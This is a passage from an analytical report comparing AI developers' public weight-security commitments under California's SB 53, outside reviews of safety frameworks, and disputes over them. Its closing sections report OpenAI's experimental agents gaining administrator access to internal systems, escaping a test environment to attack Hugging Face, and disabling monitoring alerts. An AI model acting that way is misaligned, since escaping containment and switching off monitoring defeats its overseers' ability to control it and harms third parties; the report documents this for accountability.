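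Outsiders can only partly check whether the weight-security wording in Anthropic's own document has changed. Anthropic has revised the document three times, on 2 March, 8 June and 24 July 2026, and Zhu found that the three earlier versions were no longer available on the portal that hosts it. The July version includes a changelog, which lists changes to risk thresholds and terminology but none to the security section. If the changelog is complete, the wording on weights hasn't changed since December, but readers have to trust Anthropic that it is complete. Anthropic is more open about its voluntary policy, keeping old versions online and providing marked-up comparisons for most revisions.

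One clause, on testing, can be compared with the voluntary policy. In the July text, Anthropic states that its security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness". An employee could refute this by pointing to a control that had never been independently reviewed, though "regularly" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic also lists penetration tests, a programme through which outsiders report flaws, risk assessments of third parties, and incident rehearsals. It says these "aim to help defenses remain robust", which no test result could contradict.

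The corresponding passage in version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy was the audit criterion. The newer wording is firmer in that Anthropic now states that testing takes place instead of promising to plan it. But it is less detailed, and no longer mentions a sampling audit, renowned attack specialists or reports to management.

Zhu counts the audit criterion as a commitment that moved from the voluntary policy to the compliance framework when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite didn't mention the move. Since the earlier compliance texts are unavailable, outsiders can't tell whether the testing clause was already in the framework in December or was added later.

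The move helps outsiders in one way, because SB 53 obliges Anthropic to comply with the compliance framework, whereas Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The looser clause therefore has the stronger legal backing. It doesn't specify any attackers, though other parts of the framework might.

### Compliance wording beside voluntary wording

The table compares the two companies' documents. For OpenAI's Preparedness Framework it uses the practices as METR quotes them.

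| Subject | Voluntary framework | Compliance document | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: access | "Access management" as a practice for High models | Encryption, monitoring, and limited, rate-limited access | More detail |
| OpenAI: outside checks | "Auditing and transparency" | SOC 2 Type II audits, ISO 27001 certification, test attacks | More detail |
| OpenAI: threat modelling | Security threat modelling and risk management | A "risk-based approach" to allocating resources | Softened |
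| OpenAI: supply chain | Secure development and supply chain | No mention in the security chapter | Dropped |
| OpenAI: more dangerous models | Controls while a High model is in development, and additional ones for Critical models | No link between security and risk tiers | Dropped |
| Anthropic: audits | Plans for audits, with examples of what they should include | Controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed" | Firmer verb, less detail |
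| Anthropic: deleting weights | Version 2.2 provided for deleting weights as a security measure | Zhu records the promise as removed, not moved | Dropped from both |

The most significant omission in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a link between security and risk. The framework defines three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, including a tier for models that could help experts develop novel biological weapons, but its security chapter doesn't mention the tiers. OpenAI could therefore guard its most dangerous model exactly as it guards a much weaker one without contradicting the chapter, although doing so would break the rule for Critical models in the Preparedness Framework.

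In its May announcement, OpenAI said the compliance document applies "relevant parts" of the voluntary approach to specific legal obligations. Readers need both documents to see OpenAI's full position, but SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow only the compliance document.

Zhu's comparison of successive versions of seven developers' frameworks gives no sign that SB 53 made such changes easier for the public to notice. In the three revisions completed before the law took effect, the developers' own accounts of what they had revised didn't identify 60% of the important changes. The figure was 67% for the five completed afterwards. Zhu warns that so few revisions can't support a conclusion about cause. The seven-point gap also means little because Claude models helped to classify the changes and no second person classified them independently. Still, these figures don't support Anthropic's hope that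 the law would end quiet retreats.

### xAI's withdrawn claim

xAI's statement that its security was "sufficient to prevent" theft by a motivated non-state actor was in its voluntary framework of August 2025. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted on LessWrong, quoted it while arguing that the framework did very little to reduce risk.

xAI kept the sentence in its first document for SB 53. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December, two days before the act took effect, and states that it complies with the act. From 1 January, then, xAI had a legal duty to comply with a framework that claimed an entire class of attackers couldn't steal its "critical model information". One theft by a criminal gang would have given California's Attorney General an argument that xAI had failed to comply with its own framework, whether or not xAI had made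 the claim in good faith.

The claim no longer appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. xAI now writes that it "will maintain a documented Security Goal" covering sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and "other foreseeable actors". It also says it will review the goal at least once a year.

xAI has therefore named more attackers and claimed less about them. In December it claimed that its defences would stop one class of attacker. In June it described a document listing the attackers its defences are "designed to protect against", and a defence can be designed to stop a spy agency and fail. A member of staff could find that the document doesn't exist or that nobody reviewed it, which puts the new statement on step 2 of the grid. The old claim was on step 3, since only a theft that came to light could refute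 it.

xAI names the same three controls in both versions: encryption of weights, role-based access, and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. The clearest additions are references to outside standards. xAI says it "adopted" security standards "based on" NIST SP 800-171, the US government catalogue of security requirements, with support from SOC 2 Type II evaluations. "Based on" is about as loose as "informed by", so failing to meet one of the NIST requirements wouldn't refute the statement.

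The June text also has a new paragraph on tight access controls and least privilege, the rule that people get only the permissions they need. But it is about systems that handle personal data and user content, so a reader can't assume it covers weights.

Some changes made it harder to check from inside the company whether xAI was following its framework. In December, xAI wrote that designated "risk owners" were responsible for periodic audits of how it implemented the framework, and that employees could report breaches anonymously with protection from retaliation. The June revision mentions legal and compliance reviews instead. It also removed the numerical limits on model behaviour, including one that capped answers to restricted questions about biology and chemistry at one in twenty.

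xAI hasn't explained why it dropped the security claim. Zhu found 44 material changes between the two versions, 24 of them weakening or removing a commitment, and no published account of the revision. SB 53 requires a justification within 30 days of a material modification. This doesn't prove a violation, because the act doesn't define "material" and Zhu's definition applies to individual commitments. But it would be difficult to argue that withdrawing a claim to stop a whole class of attackers is immaterial.

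xAI may have made the change out of legal caution or because of the EU Code, which it cites in footnotes and whose vocabulary it adopts. The June document also resembles OpenAI's, published a month earlier. Two consecutive sentences on residual risk are identical in both. In one, each company writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but only OpenAI's document contains risk tiers.

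The two companies may have drawn on a common source. METR (2025) had already released a sample framework for anyone to use, based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. Whatever the source, nobody could check xAI's commitment to review tiers that it hasn't defined.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 and described the new one as "significantly updated and more rigorous" (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Meta's promise to protect the most dangerous models as far as was "commercially practicable" comes from the old framework and may no longer apply.

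Zhu counts 57 added commitments in Meta's revision, far more than in any other, and one prominent weakening. Meta used to rule out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but it now allows release if its mitigations reduce the risk enough. Meta stated this change in its changelog.

Meta had been less open about an earlier edit, in March 2025, when it replaced its framework file without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available. Any security promise therefore applied to fewer models, although the wording of the security passages had not changed. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises to review the text at least annually, as SB 53 requires.

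Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. It had promised to discuss possible improvements every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In its changelog, Microsoft describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the Code both set yearly review as a minimum, so Microsoft could have kept to six months.

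Amazon's only framework in Zhu's collection dates from February 2025, before SB 53 existed. Its statements on AES-256 encryption and hardware tokens, made without a legal duty to be specific, are among the most precise control statements from any developer.

No separate SB 53 document from Google turned up. Zhu's collection, assembled by September 2026, contains separate legal documents only from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Zhu gathered these to trace commitments that had moved out of the main frameworks, so a Google document could exist outside the collection. Google may instead rely on its Frontier Safety Framework. If so, its legal duty to comply applies to a text whose security levels are recommendations to the whole field, and it is hard to see how Google could violate those.

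### The clauses on the grid

The table uses the same four steps as before.

| Clause | What would show it false | Who could see that | Step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: publishes a changelog within 30 days of a material update | A changed text with no changelog | The public | 1 |
| OpenAI: encrypts weights at rest and in transit | An unencrypted copy, if the clause covers that model | Staff with storage access, or an auditor | 2 |
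| OpenAI: holds ISO 27001 certification | No valid certificate | The certifying body or staff | 2 |
| OpenAI: granting of access "may be monitored and logged" | Nothing | Nobody | 4 |
| Anthropic: controls "regularly tested and independently reviewed" | A control that nobody independent has reviewed | Security staff or the reviewers | 2 |
| Anthropic: tests "aim to help defenses remain robust" | Nothing | Nobody | 4 |
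| xAI, December 2025: standards "sufficient to prevent" theft by a motivated non-state actor | A theft by such an actor | Whoever discovers the theft | 3 |
| xAI, June 2026: keeps a Security Goal and reviews it yearly | No such document, or a missed review | Staff, or a regulator with access | 2 |
| xAI, June 2026: standards "based on" NIST SP 800-171 | Nothing, short of ignoring the catalogue | Nobody in practice | 4 |
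| Amazon: encrypts model data on its cloud with AES-256 | An unencrypted copy there | Staff or an auditor | 2 |
| Meta and Microsoft: yearly review or discussion of the framework | A year without one | Staff | 2 |

The public could check only one of these clauses, OpenAI's promise about a changelog. That promise adds little for readers, because SB 53 already requires developers to publish justifications for material changes.

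### Security Goals and redactions in public

The Code requires signatories to define a Security Goal but not to publish it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company presents as the public summary of its EU framework, doesn't state one. The nearest equivalent is the aim of protecting weights from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", which doesn't specify who might attempt these things.

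xAI comes closer, since it lists the kinds of attacker that its goal will cover. It also goes beyond the Code's minimum, which is insiders and non-state outsiders. But "state-sponsored actors" could mean a government programme that sends the same malicious e-mail to thousands of firms, or an OC5 operation that makes xAI's weights its chief aim. The defences needed for each are years of work apart, and xAI doesn't say which it has in mind.

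Neither OpenAI nor xAI describes a redaction. In December xAI reserved the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. The June text doesn't mention redaction. Anthropic supported disclosing redactions before SB 53 required it. Its proposal for a federal law would have let companies withhold details that could compromise model security if they briefly identified and justified each omission, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

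A developer that writes in general terms from the start has nothing to mark as redacted, and that may be all that happened here. OpenAI's case is more complicated because the same text serves as a summary for the EU and as the framework itself for California. OpenAI should therefore also have given the AI Office a fuller framework. If that version contains security details that the public one lacks, California's Attorney General could argue that the missing passages are redactions, which OpenAI should have described and justified. OpenAI could reply that SB 53 requires only a description of its approach, which the public text fully provides. The act's wording seems to favour OpenAI, since it sets no minimum level of detail.

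### The case for general wording

Attackers can read these documents too, which is the reason Anthropic gave in 2024 for keeping its list of planned controls general. It is a good reason for OpenAI not to publish its rate limit, because a thief who knew the limit could copy the weights just slowly enough to stay under it. The same reason is a much weaker defence of the wording "may be monitored and logged", because any competent thief already assumes that OpenAI logs every grant of access.

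Developers also point out that controls change. Anthropic argued that a federal law shouldn't "lock in specific technical approaches", and xAI writes that it may change its approach as it gains experience. Anthropic's argument about legislation applies less well to a company's description of its own security, which the company can revise whenever it likes.

Revision takes effort. At OpenAI, legal staff oversee each update, and material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. OpenAI then publishes its reasons. This is a fair argument for leaving product names out, because a security team that wanted to switch to a better brand of login token wouldn't want to involve two boards. A statement that staff need a hardware token would not need revising after the switch. Anthropic made three revisions in just over seven months, so the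 burden seems bearable, though its changelog describes changes to thresholds and terminology, not to controls.

OpenAI's other reason is that one document has to satisfy several laws. It designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of various AI laws, and the document uses "systemic risk" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. This helps explain why it names no outside attackers, since neither law requires a company to name them publicly. California requires a description of security practices but not of the attackers they should stop, and the EU receives the Security Goal in private.

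That approach spares a company from maintaining a separate text for each jurisdiction and lets regulators compare equivalent documents. It also leaves the more ambitious promises in the voluntary documents, which OpenAI and Anthropic can revise without the justification that SB 53 requires within 30 days for changes to a compliance framework.

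## What outside reviews of the frameworks measured

Four groups outside the companies have compared or graded the frameworks. They relied on what developers publish or chose to tell them, and none inspected the systems that hold the weights. They measured different things, so the same security wording can rate well in one review and poorly in another.

### Whether the topic is there

The simplest method is to check whether a framework covers a subject at all. In December 2025, METR, which came up with the idea of such policies in 2023, checked twelve developers' frameworks for nine elements. Eleven, all but Naver's, covered model weight security. The only elements in all twelve were safeguards for deployed models, accountability and a process for updating the policy.

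METR prints excerpts from the policies under each heading and warns that some differ substantially, so readers can see how much the wording varies. The total doesn't show this variation, because METR counts Amazon, which names its encryption standard, the same way as Meta, which promises protection as far as is "commercially practicable".

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review commissioned by governments, that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. They cite this as evidence that industry commitments have expanded, but the count would also include updates that weakened a promise.

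### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Its first ratings, in October 2024, used everything developers had published, including research papers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only the frameworks. They reasoned that a framework is a formal commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Counting everything would also have favoured the companies that publish most.

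They took 65 criteria from an earlier paper, written partly by the same people, which adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a checklist, and each framework gets one of seven scores on it:

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
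| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

One researcher gave the initial scores in three of the groups, and another gave them for governance. Two more researchers then checked every score for consistency between companies. The team published a score, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement for all 780 pairs of company and criterion, so readers can identify any score or reasoning they disagree with.

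Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each. xAI and NVIDIA scored 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%, which suggests that developers could do much better by adopting what other frameworks already include. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that a framework failed.

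Small gaps in this ranking mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, moving one score from 25% to 50% would change the overall score by about 0.4 points, and three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The authors accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage addresses a criterion "partially" or "moderately".

They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. Several of the frameworks they scored are out of date because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have revised theirs. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so its current figures may differ.

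### What the security criteria rewarded

Some of the criteria concern "containment", the study's word for security against theft and against models copying themselves out. They cover how secure a model must be at each level of capability, what measures the developer will use, and what evidence shows that those measures are enough.

| What the criterion covers | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Required level of security, described in words | G42 90%, Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, OpenAI 10% |
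| Required level of security, in measurable terms | Google DeepMind 50%. Ten of the twelve scored 0% |
| Security measures, overall | Amazon 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, xAI and Naver 0% |
| Proof that the measures reach the required level | Amazon 50%, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 25%, the other eight 10% or less |
| Outside verification that the measures are enough | Anthropic and OpenAI 25% |

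Meta scored 75% for stating how secure its models must be and 10% for explaining how it would secure them. OpenAI scored 10% on the first question and 40% on the second. The two questions correspond roughly to outcome statements and control statements, and a single security grade would have hidden the difference between the scores.

G42 scored 90% on the first criterion, which rewards a clear aim. Its framework calls for security that makes it "highly unlikely" that any malicious person or organisation, including state-sponsored ones, could get the weights, but RAND doubts that anyone can currently stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind scored high because it matches RAND levels to capabilities and gives reasons. Google presents those levels as recommendations to the whole industry, so it received credit for a standard it hasn't firmly promised to meet. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge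 that their criteria check whether a framework describes a process and can't be used to judge whether the process is any good.

Amazon earned its 74% with nearly three pages of specifics, including a key-management service certified under a US federal standard, and it uses formal methods to verify some of its measures. But its overall score was only 18%, three points below Meta's. Anyone who used the overall ranking as a guide to weight security would trust Meta's framework more, even though Meta scored 10% on its security measures.

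Amazon and G42 both lead on a security criterion, though neither is among the five companies the study treats as the frontier. Companies outside those five had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frontier companies may have something to learn, or that companies under less pressure to carry out their commitments may find it easier to publish ambitious documents.

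The best score for security measures (74%) was also far above the best for safeguards against misuse (40%). The paper suggests that security teams can borrow established cybersecurity practices. If so, developers can't justify vague statements about protecting weights by saying the field is new, though they can still argue that detail helps attackers.

### "May" and "will"

The scoring penalises hedges, so a framework that says "we may consider" a step gets less credit than one that says "we will". This is because the reviewers think a framework should let outsiders examine a practice before the risk arises. On some criteria, a developer can make up for a loose promise by committing to third-party audits, which could verify what it does.

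Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use discretionary wording at the points that matter most, such as when to pause development. Executives usually keep final authority. OpenAI's leadership, for example, makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Several developers also measure their own risk against competitors' behaviour, so if one company lowers its standards, the baseline drops for the others. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better for a company's own learning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They don't call this wrong, because nobody yet knows which practices work and flexibility has some value.

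The reviews could also compare two companies' frameworks before and after a revision. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "may notify". Google DeepMind's version 2.0 stated that the safety case for a model (the argument that its risk is acceptable) "will be updated" as testing and threat models developed. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 3.0 also replaced three named oversight councils with an "appropriate governance function" and allowed Google to consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors have already created.

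These changes lowered both companies' scores on the affected criteria. Neither company gave a clear justification, and the authors point out that without one, outsiders can't tell whether the company learned something or backed away from its commitments. A company might even strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public text. The authors contrast these changes with version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which also dropped commitments but came with a long public explanation.

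None of the changes listed in the study is about protecting weights. The study is good evidence that developers quietly loosen promises, but the evidence that they have loosened promises about weight security comes from comparing the security passages themselves, as with xAI's withdrawn claim.

### A panel's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their overall conduct. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. They also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades. Not every expert graded every domain, and each could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual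 ones confidential.

Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that companies had weakened their commitments. The panel's main examples were pledges to pause development, which it said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided.

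Readers can't learn much about weight security from these grades. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess practices such as spending on cybersecurity to protect weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a company could test thoroughly whether its model helps hackers and still keep the weights on a badly guarded server.

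In the safety frameworks domain, one of six, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These grades aren't fully independent of the SaferAI study, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied, though its own panel did the grading. The two reviews also differ in what counts as a good mark. SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework 34% and the panel gave it a B-, although the panel was grading a later version.

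The evidence shown to the panel also matters. For its previous edition, in winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute prepared an evidence sheet that sets the EU Code's security commitment beside each company's framework. Anthropic's entry says that its standard states which attackers are in and out of scope. Google DeepMind's entry says that its framework refers to RAND's levels without specifying measures. SaferAI gave Google high scores for the same reference. The entries on Meta's and xAI's mitigations cover misuse filters and safety training but don't mention protecting the weights.

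### Whether the claims are believable

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, asked whether AI companies' security claims were true and whether the security they claimed would be enough. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all recently said that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons, so their case for safety depended partly on extremists being unable to steal the weights.

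He judged the companies against RAND's SL3, because criminals who stole a model might publish it. He concluded that they either didn't claim to be secure against hacker groups or made dubious claims that they were. His reasons differed by company.

Anthropic claimed to be highly protected against most attackers, including organised cybercrime groups. Stein-Perlman thought that would be adequate if true, but he doubted it because the standard excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. He thought the exclusion probably covered many employees, and many outsiders can hack an employee's account and gain that employee's access. He also guessed that Anthropic had added the exclusion because it couldn't meet the older wording in time.

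OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It didn't name the attackers it thought it was protected against, and it didn't explicitly say it met its own standard for High models. Stein-Perlman guessed OpenAI's security was slightly above SL2, but gave no evidence.

Google DeepMind said, without offering justification, that it had implemented SL2, the level its framework recommended at the time. The reviewer found the claim "totally credible" but objected that SL2 wouldn't keep criminals from stealing models that were already dangerous. Google has since raised its recommendation for such models to Level 2+.

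xAI claimed that its standards were sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor. Stein-Perlman called this very implausible, since few technology companies are that secure and even Google doesn't claim to be. xAI had shown nothing to suggest that it was better protected than its competitors. He added that, on the day xAI made the claim, the press reported that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot. That is evidence of carelessness with user data and only weak evidence about the weights.

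Google and xAI both made claims without supporting them, and he believed only the more modest one. That is a sensible way to judge when nobody can inspect the companies' security, but it relies on general knowledge of how secure technology companies tend to be. If a company did have unusually strong security, its claim would seem just as implausible until it provided evidence.

None of the four companies appears to have replied to this appraisal. Anthropic later explained why it excluded more insiders, but the explanation covers only employees who might steal a model themselves. It doesn't address Stein-Perlman's point about outsiders who take over an employee's account. xAI withdrew its claim ten months later without giving a reason, so the withdrawal doesn't show that he was right.

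### One sentence under each method

The August 2025 framework in which xAI claimed to stop motivated non-state thieves shows how far the results can diverge.

| Review | What it asked | Result for xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Does the framework address weight security? | Yes, one of eleven that do |
| Stelling and colleagues | Does it set out the security measures in detail? | 0%, joint lowest |
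| Future of Life Institute, winter 2025 | What mitigations does it describe? | The entry doesn't mention the claim |
| Stein-Perlman | Is the claim believable? | Very implausible |

Each result is reasonable for the question asked. The framework addressed theft but gave no measures, and the claim was bold for a company with no evidence to show.

xAI's claim also had a merit that none of the reviews rewarded, since it named an attacker and a single theft could refute it. OpenAI's framework named no attackers, and it got 40% for its security measures. xAI's current document lists a few controls, so it would probably score above zero on the same criterion, even though xAI has withdrawn the claim. A developer that used such scores as its guide could raise its mark by adding controls to the list while withdrawing every claim about what they achieve.

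### Whether the promise is kept

A review of documents can't establish whether a developer does what it has written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, because they take the texts at face value, they may underrate a company with strong security that publishes little and overrate one that writes detailed commitments and ignores them. They add that outsiders can't tell two such companies apart without independent audits. The Future of Life Institute likewise says it has to assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation.

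Agreement among the reviews doesn't make up for this, because they draw on some of the same people as well as the same evidence. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the SaferAI study, was also a chapter lead on the *International AI Safety Report*. Such overlap is expected in a small field, but if several reviews rank the same company first, their rankings may all reflect the same well-written document.

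Stelling and colleagues give one example of a broken promise. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Anyone could see that the card was missing, but the public can seldom see a lapse in weight security.

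## What happened when published statements were tested

People have seldom held a frontier developer to the exact words of its safety documents. In the clearest cases so far, critics disputed which insiders Anthropic's security standard covered, a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a model without promised safeguards, and California sued OpenAI over its assurances about testing. Only the Anthropic dispute concerned weight security, but the OpenAI cases show how a developer accused of breaking its word can defend what it wrote.

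### Anthropic's footnote on insiders

Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that its ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. On 14 May, Anthropic published version 2.2 of the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders as two separate groups. Eight days later, it launched Claude Opus 4 and announced that its ASL-3 protections were in place.

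The new wording excluded from the standard any insider who was highly sophisticated or under a state's control, whereas the old wording excluded only insiders who were both.

Anthropic also used "sophisticated" in an unusual sense. The exclusion applies to insiders who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights", so it depends on access rather than skill. An engineer in her first month could count as sophisticated if her job involves a training cluster. The standard therefore left out many employees who had a route to the weights, while still covering those who had none.

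Critics objected to the timing, since Anthropic had loosened the requirement days before announcing that it had met it. They also pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered. Anthropic hadn't said what it meant by "systems that process model weights", which could be a few tightly guarded servers or every machine on which a researcher runs a model.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that under the older policy Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement the required safeguards before reaching the next level. This commitment would explain the new footnote if, as Stein-Perlman guessed, Anthropic couldn't meet the old wording in time.

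Anthropic called the edit a "minor revision". It later said that theft by an employee contributed little to the risk the standard was meant to reduce. When it announced the protections, it also said that its policy let it deploy a model under a higher standard even if it was not sure the model needed it. By that account, Anthropic was being cautious with Opus 4 and may not have been obliged to meet ASL-3.

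The public evidence doesn't show why Anthropic made the change. The company had begun work on ASL-3 before any of its models required the standard, so by May it probably knew which parts were hard to meet. That is consistent with the critics' suspicion, but also with Anthropic finding that a requirement was unrealistic and correcting it before claiming to meet the standard. Internal security assessments from that spring could show which explanation is right, but outsiders don't have them.

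Nobody has shown that Anthropic's claim to meet ASL-3 was false. Anthropic made the claim after amending its policy, and under the amended policy it could be true even if an engineer with cluster access could have stolen the weights. A week and a half earlier, the same vulnerability might have refuted it. The label "ASL-3" didn't change, so a customer who had read the old policy would have had no reason to suspect that it now meant less.

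A journalist found a similar change that month. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its next level, ASL-4, before training models that reached ASL-3. The definition was to include the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations" to show that a model was getting close. Anthropic had since removed the promise. A spokesperson pointed to the old versions of the policy on Anthropic's website, but the main version history didn't mention the removal, and readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find it. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, which covered the first part of the promised definition, but less specifically.

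### OpenAI and the GPT-5.3-Codex clause

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the release had broken California law.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so releasing the model without the safeguards would have been a violation, five weeks after the law took effect.

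OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are needed only when a model has both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods.

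OpenAI's defence was about what the clause meant. If the clause applied to every High model, OpenAI needed safeguards it hadn't claimed to have. If it applied only to those with long-range autonomy, OpenAI could release this model without the safeguards, provided it was right that the model lacked that ability. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement either.

OpenAI's public statements also differed on whether the model had reached the threshold. In the model's system card, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High, but was treating it as High and "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it was "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported at the launch. A reader of the system card could argue that a model treated as High by choice doesn't trigger the framework's duties, but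 that argument is harder to make from Altman's post.

"Activating the associated safeguards" also suggests that OpenAI had activated every safeguard the framework attaches to a High rating. The launch announcement listed safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement informed by threat intelligence. Most of these protect against misuse by customers. Automated monitoring could also catch a model misbehaving on its own, but OpenAI didn't say there whether it used monitoring for that.

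The ambiguity could help OpenAI show that it had described its compliance in good faith, but good faith is no defence to breaking the framework. A court would have to decide what the clause required before it could rule on whether OpenAI broke the framework, and nobody has asked a court to do so. The Attorney General doesn't appear to have taken any public action on the allegation.

OpenAI has since published its Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document, so a similar complaint about a newer model would have to start from that text. A dispute over weight security could take the same course, because the Preparedness Framework's security controls also depend on a High rating. If someone found that a model's weights were poorly guarded, OpenAI could argue that it had treated the model as High only as a precaution.

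### No confirmed theft of weights

No frontier developer appears to have confirmed a theft of its model weights in 2025 or 2026. No theft has therefore disproved an outcome statement about weights, including the strong one xAI made and later withdrew. This is weak evidence that the statements were true, since a theft can go unnoticed or unreported.

The 2026 incidents in which models reached outside systems tested containment, not protection against weight theft. A related incident is more relevant to weight theft because it involved access to a developer's own systems. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

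If those systems held weights, the incident would be directly relevant to OpenAI's statement that it restricts weight access to authorised staff. OpenAI's security staff would know whether they held weights, but the complaint's introduction doesn't identify the systems or mention weights, so the allegation doesn't show the statement to be false.

In May 2026, OpenAI said that it ran models in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted "by default". In July, agents in a test environment got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attack did not disprove OpenAI's statement, because a default can have exceptions and can fail. If OpenAI had written that its test environments "have no route to the public internet", the attack would have disproved that statement.

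Two other details affect how strongly a developer's silence about theft suggests that none occurred. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, which had lasted about two and a half days. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

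OpenAI says it monitors its weights continuously. The reports don't establish whether the disabled monitoring covered the weights. If it did, the statement was false while the monitoring was off, and the company might have missed a copy of them being taken out during that time. Even if it didn't, a reader should put less trust in a company's claim to have seen no sign of theft when an agent has managed to disable some of its monitoring.

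### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* described the case as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The suit is also the most serious test so far of a frontier developer's public statements about its safeguards.

California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to keep models from breaking out. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it (*California AG sues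 OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

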